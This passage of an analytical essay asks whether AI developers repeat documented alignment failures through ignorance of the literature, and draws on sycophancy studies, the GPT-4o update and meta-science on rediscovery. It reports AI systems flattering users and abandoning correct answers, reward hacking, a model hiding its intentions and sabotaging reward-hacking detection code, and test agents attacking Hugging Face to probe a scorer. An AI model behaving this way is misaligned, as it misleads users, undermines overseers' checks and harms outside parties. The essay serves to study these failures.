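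These early questions were somewhat artificial, since few people begin a conversation by summarizing their politics. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used more natural requests and tested five assistants: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
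|---|---|
| Said that they liked a poem, argument or solution, or that they disliked it | Gave the same text warmer feedback if the user liked it and harsher feedback if not |
| Answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions |
| Suggested a wrong answer while professing to be unsure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% in the case of Llama 2; GPT-4 held up best |
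| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the mistake, though they could name the right poet when asked |

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the human judgements behind RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared, and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user. A feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. They fitted a weight α to each feature φ, so that the probability of a rater preferring A was

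1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))).

This simple formula predicted 71.3% of new judgements correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of what raters preferred, though they also tended to prefer truthful answers.

No single feature shifted preferences by more than about six percentage points, enough to turn an even choice into 56 to 44. Training can magnify a preference that slight. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24, and under a KL penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(0.24/β). With β = 0.05, that is a factor of about 120. A model that started out flattering users half the time would end up flattering them more than 99% of the time if nothing in the reward counteracted this.

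When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the model also rewarded truth. They found a partial remedy, which was to show the reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. When they used its scores to pick the best of many answers, the chosen answers were more truthful than those chosen without the request.

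People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their mistake to one that corrects it. A reward based on their approval therefore needs something to offset that preference, and their approval is poor evidence that the offset is strong enough. Sharma and colleagues had published this lesson, along with their test questions, eighteen months before the April update, so anyone designing the update could have learned it.

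It is less certain that the published tests would have caught the update. The first test in the table comes close to a user asking about a cereal cafe. None of the four tests checks whether a model validates users' doubts, fuels their anger or urges them to act on impulse, which OpenAI later listed among the update's faults. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no work that checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, thinks the company definitely should have had sycophancy tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what they would have shown.

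### Whether OpenAI knew

OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so they did not need to read Sharma's paper to know about it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, points out that the Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and lists the public test sets for sycophancy from 2022 and 2023.

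The accounts differ on whether staff flagged the sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a team called Model Behavior, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the new version too eager to validate users. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if nobody included those discussions in the formal review. Even so, the employees remember the company knowing more than OpenAI's account suggests.

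So the second condition for harm probably isn't met here. The company had the knowledge, though perhaps not everyone who approved the launch did. A product manager can know the word "sycophancy" without knowing why a model that users prefer in an A/B test may still be sycophantic. If that is what happened, reading Sharma and colleagues might have helped, but so would listening to the coworkers who had spoken up.

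The third condition is also doubtful. Before April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for misbehaviour such as deception mainly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a launch. OpenAI might therefore have launched the model despite a bad score for sycophancy, as it did despite the testers' doubts. The company has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when its only evidence is testers' impressions.

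The harm from the missing test is hard to estimate. The update was fully live for about three days, and Georgetown Law cites reports that it endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. But these cases span several months and more than one version of the model, so they show the harm a chatbot like this may do, not how much the missing test caused.

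### Reward hacking where its discoverers work

If known failures recurred mainly because developers had not read about them, they should be rare at companies run by the people who first described them. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei is its chief executive. OpenAI publicised the boat that went round in circles in the game *CoastRunners*, and two of their co-authors on the 2016 paper worked there for years.

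In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its products. In one experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward and then trained it in real programming environments. These environments came from the development of Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model learned to cheat. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do any of this. Anthropic reported that when it asked the model to help with code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time.

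Strictly forbidding the model to cheat made the wider misbehaviour more likely. This is useful to know because an engineer who noticed cheating might well have tried a ban first. A plausible reason for the effect is that a model which cheats despite a ban, and is rewarded anyway, also learns to disobey. Inoculation prompting avoids this by permitting the cheating during training.

The experiment also shows that at least some of Anthropic's training environments had loopholes, since a model can only learn to cheat where cheating works. This was nine years after *Concrete Problems*, which Anthropic's founders helped write. The researchers had supplied hints, however, so the study doesn't show how often a model would find the loopholes unaided. It was also a deliberate experiment and harmed no customers. The loopholes probably come from the scale of training rather than from ignorance. A developer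 needs a very large number of training tasks, each with its own automatic scoring, and a developer who knows that scoring can go wrong still has to find which tasks have errors.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and did real damage. OpenAI invited in two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, including Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research, who worked on the premises for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given unsolvable tasks by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating.

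That is reward hacking on a scale that nobody had in mind in 2016, though the motive is familiar. The motive is inferred from what the agents wrote while they worked, and METR relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to sort through more than a thousand very long records. If the inference is right, OpenAI's engineers almost certainly knew about the general problem. They may not have expected agents to go so far for a score, and no paper on reward hacking offers a method that would reliably have stopped them. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack, so its findings explain the agents' conduct much better than the company's.

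### Rewards that could see the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and a person or another program can read those thoughts for signs of cheating. This works only as long as the model has no incentive to disguise them. If the reward depends on the written thoughts, training may teach the model to leave out incriminating ones and cheat anyway. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety. Its many co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

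Anthropic nevertheless disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some scientific and technical problems. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error of the same kind had affected Opus 4.6.

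Anthropic's own staff were among Korbak's co-authors, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the company as a whole. But the engineers who built the tasks may not have known about the warning. A large developer has many groups writing environments in parallel, and one group that has never heard the warning can make a mistake that affects the whole company. Giving those engineers the paper might have helped a little. An automatic check that altered only the reasoning in a sample of episodes, to see whether the reward changed, would have helped more.

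The harm is uncertain, because scoring code with access to the reasoning may not use it. If a task's score depends only on whether a file ends up in the right folder, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look better. But some scores come from another model that reads the whole record, and it may give a lower score if the reasoning openly states a plan to cheat. At the least, Anthropic and outside researchers now have less reason to trust the written reasoning of these models.

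### Pressure, process and missing fixes

Most commentators on the ChatGPT update blamed something other than ignorance, though they disagreed about what. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thought training methods were far from the only problem. Georgetown Law pointed to the loss of safety staff. OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of human-level AI reportedly left in the following months. People who leave take their knowledge with them, so this explanation overlaps with ignorance.

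OpenAI's later actions help to distinguish between the explanations. Within about a week, it started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early summer the two companies ran their in-house tests, including some for sycophancy, on each other's models. OpenAI could do this within weeks or months, so it already had the money and skill but had given the work a low priority, which points to weak process.

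Commercial pressure explains better than ignorance why OpenAI kept the version it restored. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and these included the restored version, which dated from March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, was less validating. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

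Commercial pressure also pushed OpenAI to fix the problem, though. The users who complained loudest in April were customers, and the company withdrew the update within days of hearing from them. It lacked a way to find out before the launch that people who liked individual answers would dislike the chatbot as a whole.

The last explanation, that no adequate fix existed, has some merit. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require companies to substantially change how they develop and train models. Anthropic's record suggests the same. It had a sycophancy test in 2022, and the following year Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 backed down on almost every question, though the 2022 test might have missed this because it measured agreement with a user's stated opinions. But a developer that cannot fix sycophancy in general can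 still decline to release a version that is plainly worse than the last one, and OpenAI needed only to compare the two versions to do that.

### Developers with few alignment researchers

Ignorance of the alignment literature should be most common at developers with little or no alignment staff, and less common at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have employed many of the people who wrote it. A good study would compare developers that have few or no alignment staff with others of similar size that have more, using the same tests, to see whether known failures last longer where fewer people know about them. No one seems to have published such a study.

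The closest evidence comes from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 publicly available versions of models from five families, covering every training stage that could be obtained. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so at least some of the time. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

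If this kind of sycophancy came mainly from ignorance, some well-informed developer should have avoided it by October 2026. None of the five families did, which suggests a shared cause, such as their training methods. But five families is a very small sample, and the sycophancy may still be worse in some than in others. Yao and colleagues did not group the developers by their alignment staff, and a small developer's model can also become sycophantic by training on answers from another developer's model.

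The older results don't favour companies with more alignment staff either. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 resisted suggested wrong answers best and Llama 2 worst, while Claude, whose developer had written the first test, did badly when challenged. But the models differed in size and ability as well as in who made them, so this ranking is almost no evidence of whether reading the literature helps. Staff numbers may also be a poor measure of what a company knows, since a few engineers who have read the right papers may be enough. DeepSeek's reports, for example, show that it knew about reward hacking.

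### The failures nobody publishes

All of this evidence depends on what companies choose to reveal. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI published only summaries of its fixes for sycophancy and had not arranged independent verification. In August 2026 the company was more open about the Hugging Face attack, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters it had not disclosed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that the removals, apart from those it marks, did not affect its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

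Records of what a company's models did are not enough to establish why the company failed. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations in which outsiders can interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The interviews would matter most for this question, because only the people involved can say whether they knew of a warning, and even they may misremember. A company facing lawsuits has a motive to understate what it knew, and a former employee who opposed a decision may remember the warning as clearer than it was.

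Published cases are also a biased sample, because a developer has to recognise a failure before it can report it, and one that has never heard of reward hacking may file the same event as an ordinary bug. If ignorance caused half of all such failures, and informed developers published half of theirs while uninformed ones published one in twenty, ignorance would account for only one published failure in eleven. Three published failures picked at random would then include none caused by ignorance about 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% if every failure became public. The three published failures discussed here, the ChatGPT update, the July attack and the exposed reasoning, are good evidence that a company can know of a danger and still run into it, but very weak evidence of how often developers fail because they have never heard of the danger.

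## When independent rediscovery confirms a result and when it wastes effort

A developer who has never heard of reward hacking may still discover it, for instance by noticing that a coding model has rewritten its tests. Some people count this as a benefit of unfamiliarity, because someone who wasn't looking for the failure found it. Others object that the developer spent months on a result that was already published. Both can be right, since the discovery may add evidence but take more work than that evidence justified.

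### What a second finding adds

Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that training on users' approval makes models sycophantic. A team then reports a result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second team, working independently, reports equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, but they stay at 4 to 1 if the second team only repeats the first team's report.

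People outside the second team often don't know whether it borrowed the result. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, an experiment supports it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and there is a 50% chance that the second team copied. The first result raises the odds to 4 to 1. Because a copy always agrees with the original, the second report had a 90% chance of agreeing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false, so it raises the odds only to 6 to 1, or 86%. Unpublished failures also weaken the evidence. If both reports were independent but two other teams had run the experiment, found nothing and not published, the four results together would leave the claim at even odds.

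Multiplying four by four is correct only if the teams' errors are unrelated. Teams that have never met can make the same mistake, for example by relying on the same faulty benchmark, and AI researchers share many of their tools and habits. But a team that has read the first paper can still supply independent evidence by training a different model and collecting the new data that confirmation requires.

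Not knowing the alignment literature can still protect against one kind of bias. People who expect to find sycophancy may choose the tests most likely to reveal it, or stop testing once they have found some. A capabilities engineer who finds it by accident had no such expectation, and colleagues may take the engineer's report more seriously than a warning from someone who works on AI safety. The report might even persuade the researchers in Gates's interviews who wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems.

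### What it costs

The most obvious waste is searching for an answer that has already been published. Suppose a team spends twelve person-months discovering why its agent fails, when it could have read the original paper and repeated the main experiment in two. Either approach would confirm the original result equally well, so the extra ten person-months added nothing. Medical researchers have measured this kind of waste, but nobody seems to have measured it in AI research.

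Rediscovery also takes time, and a company may release the agent before its engineers understand the failure. The delay is likely to be longest for failures that are rare or hard to see, which users are also least likely to report.

People who worked on a problem earlier often know which fixes don't work, and someone who rediscovers it starts without that knowledge. That person might try a strict ban on cheating, for example, or come up with inoculation prompting without checking whether related prompts bring the behaviour back. But knowing about old failures can also mislead researchers. A method that failed on small models may work on larger ones, and someone who has never read about the failure is more likely to try it again.

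### Problems and remedies

Rediscovery is usually better evidence that a problem is real than that a remedy works. If one team sees a game-playing agent steer a boat in circles to collect points, and another team using very different software sees a model rewrite the tests it was supposed to pass, then reward hacking is probably not a quirk of either system.

When two people independently propose the same fix, this shows only that the fix is easy to think of, and bad fixes are as easy to think of as good ones. The resemblance between Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward and Dewey's earlier proposal is therefore hardly any evidence that an agent can safely learn its goal from experience. The penalty for drifting from the original model has much better support because later teams tested it on language models, where it could have failed.

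A problem that has only been described in theory needs testing too. A second author independently thinking of Byrnes's example of the step counter on a paint shaker would add very little evidence that the problem is real, whereas an agent actually doing it would add a great deal.

### Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning

In 2020 two groups of mainstream machine learning researchers described failures closely related to goal misgeneralization. Robert Geirhos and colleagues wrote about "shortcut learning", in which a model relies on a rule that works on the usual tests but fails in harder conditions. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them may miss a cow on a beach. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied "underspecification", in which one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave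 differently in use. They found that models differing only in their random starting point diverged on harder tests, including some in medical imaging.

Alignment researchers had reached a similar idea in a different way. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued, largely on theoretical grounds, that a trained system might acquire an objective that differs from its training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, then demonstrated this failure in game-playing agents.

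Langosco's team knew of related mainstream research. They present goal misgeneralization as a type of out-of-distribution failure, which occurs on data unlike the training data, and note that researchers usually study such failures in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They also claim that no earlier academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. The mainstream had some contact with alignment too, since Geirhos and colleagues discuss reward hacking by that name. But their account of shortcuts draws mainly on image recognition, language processing and animal learning, and it doesn't depend on Hubinger's argument.

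The work on images and medical scans therefore gives some independent support to the broad claim that good training results don't show which rule a system has learned. It gives much less support to the narrower claim that an agent may competently pursue the wrong goal. A classifier that relies on grass isn't pursuing any goal, so evidence for the narrower claim had to come from work on agents.

One of Langosco's experiments shows the difference. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes it as a game in which the agent earns rewards by opening boxes and uses up a key on each one. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept skilfully collecting keys, most of which were now useless. An agent that had lost its abilities would have failed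 to collect them.

This distinction matters when choosing a fix. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the effects of its actions and one that predicts the reward. Improving the first part would normally make the agent more reliable in unfamiliar situations. But if the second part has learned to predict high reward for the wrong outcomes, the same improvement makes the agent more effective at pursuing them. A capabilities researcher who knew only about shortcut learning would know to test an agent in unusual levels, but might not expect better planning to make its behaviour worse.

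Alignment researchers could also have gained from reading the deep learning literature. Ngo and colleagues observe that most earlier warnings about misaligned AI used abstract concepts, and that those that discussed deep learning engaged little with its literature. Anyone writing such a warning after 2020 could have cited the experiments on shortcuts and underspecification instead of relying on thought experiments.

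Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels may reduce the problem, because the agent then has to learn to tell the reward from its proxy. Variety is a familiar remedy in machine learning, so a second group would have added little by suggesting it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) added more by comparing an alternative with domain randomization, a common version of this remedy that trains agents on randomly varied environments.

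Training usually aims to maximise average reward. Suppose the coin in a video game is worth 1 point and lies at the right end of 99% of the training levels. An agent that always runs right, and never gets the coin elsewhere, averages 0.99, while an agent that looks for the coin averages 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore produce the agent that always runs right.

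Regret is the difference between the best reward obtainable in a level and the reward the agent gets. The minimax objective is to minimize expected regret when an opponent chooses the mix of levels. The opponent here would choose only levels with the coin elsewhere, where an agent that runs to the right has a regret of 1. Training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible value therefore can't produce that agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a general version of this result. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained by domain randomization showed goal misgeneralization. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods were more robust, though these methods didn't always find the minimax regret policy. The approach also needs levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior, since an opponent can't choose levels that the developers can't generate.

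### Language models as characters

In September 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus published a forum post, "Simulators", about what language models are. A model trained to predict text has to imitate whoever seems to be writing it, who may be a physicist in one document and a fraudster in the next. janus distinguished the model from the characters it produces, just as we distinguish a physics simulation from the objects in it. On this view, a chatbot's helpful assistant is one of many characters the model can produce, and the model itself may have no single set of goals.

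One commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* gives a statistical version of this idea, in which the base model contains a prior over personas and fine-tuning conditions that prior on new data. This could explain emergent misalignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its character is decent rather than malicious, and that a malicious character is three times as likely as a decent one to write each piece of insecure code in the training data. After six examples, the odds that the character is malicious are 3⁶ to 99, or about 7 to 1. Training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows how a few insecure programs could change a model's behaviour in conversations unrelated to programming.

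Laboratory researchers didn't rediscover this idea independently. Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind and two co-authors cited janus's post in a 2023 *Nature* paper on role play in language models. Ngo credits janus, Fiora, nostalgebraist and Cleo Nardo with developing the ideas about personas, and says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is picking up some of these ideas. A commenter strongly disagrees that Anthropic is only now doing so, and thinks the recent work is mostly an attempt to convince other laboratories, and perhaps also to test how far the persona framing applies.

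If either account is right, the later researchers' agreement with janus adds little evidence, much as when a second report repeats the first. But their experiments did add evidence. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal feature they associated with a toxic persona was more active in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour.

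The same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues, in research with Anthropic, averaged a model's internal activity over replies that showed a trait such as sycophancy, and subtracted the average over replies that didn't. Adding the resulting "persona vector" to the model's activity made the trait stronger. They could also use the vector to predict which training data would push a model towards the trait. These experiments could have failed, because flattery about a poem and flattery about a business plan might have had nothing in common inside the model.

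A capabilities researcher who ignored "Simulators" in 2022 therefore missed a promising idea that came with no test or training method. Even the commenter who described the prior over personas thought the idea was off-target in ways that weren't obvious at the time, and gave it "maybe a B+ for conceptual work". Laboratory researchers later published a version developers could use under their own names, and nobody needed the forum post to find it.

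### Merton on multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that multiple discovery, in which several people reach the same result independently, is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases; 179 had two discoverers and the rest had three or more. About a fifth of the discoveries were made again within a year, and about a third were made again only after ten years or more.

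Merton's explanation was that discoveries depend on existing knowledge and on which problems people are paying attention to. Once the necessary ideas and instruments exist, several able people are likely to be close to the answer. He thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had others if competitors had not dropped the work on learning that someone had beaten them.

Merton saw benefits in this redundancy, since having several groups at work makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. If each group independently has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two groups and 97% with ten. The second group adds 21 percentage points and the eleventh adds less than one. Merton asked what number of groups is best, beyond which another adds too little to be worthwhile, but he did not claim to have solved the problem.

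Redundancy also makes other scientists more likely to notice a discovery and use it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 to little effect, and they became widely known only after others reached similar results in 1900. Finally, a second discovery helps confirm the first, though Merton acknowledged that people have sometimes independently made the same error.

The case for duplicated research only partly supports leaving the alignment literature unread. Having more groups work on a problem raises the chance that someone solves it, but a team that works out in 2026 what someone published in 2016 doesn't raise that chance unless everyone has forgotten the original. A better argument is that if a well-known capabilities researcher rediscovers an alignment result, other capabilities researchers will probably hear of it. But they would also hear of it if the same researcher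 had read the original and recommended it.

### Why a group that shares less can be more reliable

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made a more precise case for restricting information in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He imagines four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. They understand the old treatment well, so only work on the new one gives evidence about which is better. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better.

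Researchers C and D try the new treatment. It is in fact better, but both get a disappointing result. Such a result occurs 40% of the time if the treatment is better and 60% if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

| Researcher | Belief at the start that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
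|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If everyone sees both results, all four fall below 50% and nobody tries the new treatment again, so they never find out that they were wrong. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this isn't rare. If D sees only her own result, she carries on, and one encouraging result of the same strength would bring her back to 66%.

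Zollman then simulated small groups of researchers 10,000 times each, with random starting beliefs and a new treatment that was in fact better. Each researcher in a "cycle" saw the results of two neighbours. A "wheel" was a cycle in which one member also exchanged results with everybody, and everyone in a "complete" network saw all the results. The cycle settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network.

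The cycle was more reliable because a run of unlucky results influenced only a few people, and the others kept testing the new treatment. Good results also spread slowly, so the cycle needed many more rounds to reach agreement. Zollman found the same pattern when he tried every possible network of up to six people. Networks with fewer links were generally more reliable, and the fastest networks had links between all or nearly all pairs of people.

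In 2010 he extended the model so that researchers could consider any success rate for either method, and the cycle again did best. He also found that researchers with strong initial opinions could keep testing a neglected option even if they shared everything. Combining strong opinions with little sharing worked badly, because the group stayed divided for too long. A group benefits from disagreement that lasts long enough to test each option and then ends.

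### How narrow the effect is

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated 1,000 patients per round. With a difference this small, the new treatment succeeds in fewer than half of the 1,000 cases about 46% of the time, so misleading results are nearly as common as helpful ones. If the new treatment's success rate is 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time.

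In groups of ten, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 51%, and disappeared at 52.5%. This advantage grew when researchers had fewer patients per round and shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate of 50.1%, the complete network chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle chose correctly in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

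So restricting communication helps only when few people are working on a question, their samples are small and the options are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They would prefer some researchers to keep testing the less popular option, or the whole group to demand more data before abandoning it. They mention related models in which communication helps, because the researchers already explore on their own or because biased participants are trying to sway the group. But they don't dismiss the effect, and they cite two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence of a similar one.

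Zollman supports his argument with the history of research on stomach ulcers. According to the usual story, a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, and the medical profession abandoned the correct theory, that bacteria cause ulcers, for about thirty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language publications from the decade before Palmer's study and found hardly any research on the bacterial theory. If most researchers had given up on the theory before the study appeared, its wide circulation can't have been the main reason they abandoned it.

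Radomski and colleagues add that other examples are hard to find, and that a widely read mistake also has more readers who might spot it. Reading the literature does little good if the reader doesn't act on it. Palmer cited a 1940 study which pointed out that his method of staining tissue was unsuitable for finding these bacteria, but he used the method anyway.

### Whether alignment research meets the conditions

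Alignment research probably meets the condition about the number of researchers. Transformer estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, and only a handful may work on a narrow topic such as MONA. The condition about small samples holds for some questions. Training a large model many times is expensive, so a team may have to judge a method by a few runs. But a team testing a finished model for sycophancy can cheaply collect thousands of answers in a day.

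Some options in alignment research are often much better than others, as the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 showed. When the differences are this large, the simulations suggest that withholding results would mainly slow researchers down.

Nobody knows whether the options are nearly equal for some of the most important questions, such as whether a brain-like reward would keep a very capable agent safe. No experiment has answered these questions directly, so researchers have no results to learn from, whether they are isolated or well connected. The more immediate danger is that too few people pursue one of the options, as Byrnes thinks has happened with his own line of work. More funding for neglected approaches would address that directly, whereas a capabilities researcher who has never heard of Byrnes is unlikely to take up his research by accident.

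In Zollman's models, everyone also works on the same question, and he recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected. Each researcher in a cycle still sees their neighbors' results, so the whole group can eventually adopt a good treatment. A capabilities researcher who never reads alignment papers and records a model's cheating as a bug in a private database exchanges no information with alignment researchers.

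Ngo wants to protect half-formed alignment ideas from early criticism by machine learning researchers so that people don't abandon them too soon. That aim is closer to Zollman's argument, and it gives capabilities researchers no reason to avoid finished results.

Teams can also get independent findings by working separately for a limited time. The scientists who made the first image of a black hole split into four teams and compared their images only after each team had produced its own. Any similarity between the images was therefore unlikely to come from one team influencing the others. An AI company could have two teams look for faults in a new model separately, then compare notes before its release. Both teams could read the alignment literature first, as long as neither saw the other's results before the comparison.

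## What other sciences have measured about the cost of not reading

Medical researchers have been measuring the waste from repeated trials since the early 1990s. A clinical trial leaves a dated record of the treatment, the number of patients and the result, so researchers can work out what the next team could have known.

### Thirty-three trials of streptokinase

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate. If trial i gives an estimate yᵢ with variance vᵢ, which is usually smaller in larger trials, the simplest combined estimate is

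Σ(yᵢ / vᵢ) / Σ(1 / vᵢ),

so precise trials count for more. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial comes out. This produces a running total, from which a reader can see when the answer first became clear and how much the later trials changed it.

*Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) applied the method to 15 treatments for heart attacks. Its best-known example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, which researchers tested in 33 trials between 1959 and 1988. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results already showed a statistically significant fall in deaths. The odds of dying with the drug were 0.74 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). If 19% of untreated patients die, the drug would reduce that to about 15%, or four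 fewer deaths per hundred patients.

The other 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients, 84% of them in two very large trials, GISSI (11,712 patients) and ISIS-2 (17,187), and hardly changed the estimate. But *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) points out that doctors did not widely recommend clot-dissolving drugs until these two trials had confirmed the effect. The earlier trials were available, but they were small and few people acted on them. GISSI and ISIS-2 may have saved many lives because doctors acted on their results, even if they added little evidence.

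Whether they added so little evidence depends on the standard of proof. A researcher who tests for significance at the 5% level after every trial has many chances of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced tests of a useless drug, the chance that at least one is significant is about 19%. *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction* (Boesen and Gluud, 2024) corrects for this by requiring a more extreme result while the number of patients is small, and it also allows for disagreement between trials. Its figures imply that about 4,130 patients would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in deaths if every trial measured the same effect. If a share D of the uncertainty in the combined estimate comes from differences between trials, the number needed is 4,130 / (1 − D). The paper puts D at 52%, which gives about 8,600 patients.

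| Analysis | Standard of proof | When the trials met it |
|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Significant at the 5% level | 1973, after 8 trials |
| Egger and Davey Smith | Significant at the 0.1% level | 1977, after 15 trials |
| Boesen and Gluud | Corrected for repeated testing, D = 52% | 1985, at the end of a trial called ISAM |
| Boesen and Gluud | The same, with D = 75% | At the end of GISSI |
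| Boesen and Gluud | Only trials that compared the drug with a placebo or no treatment | Borderline at the end of GISSI, stronger with ISIS-2 |

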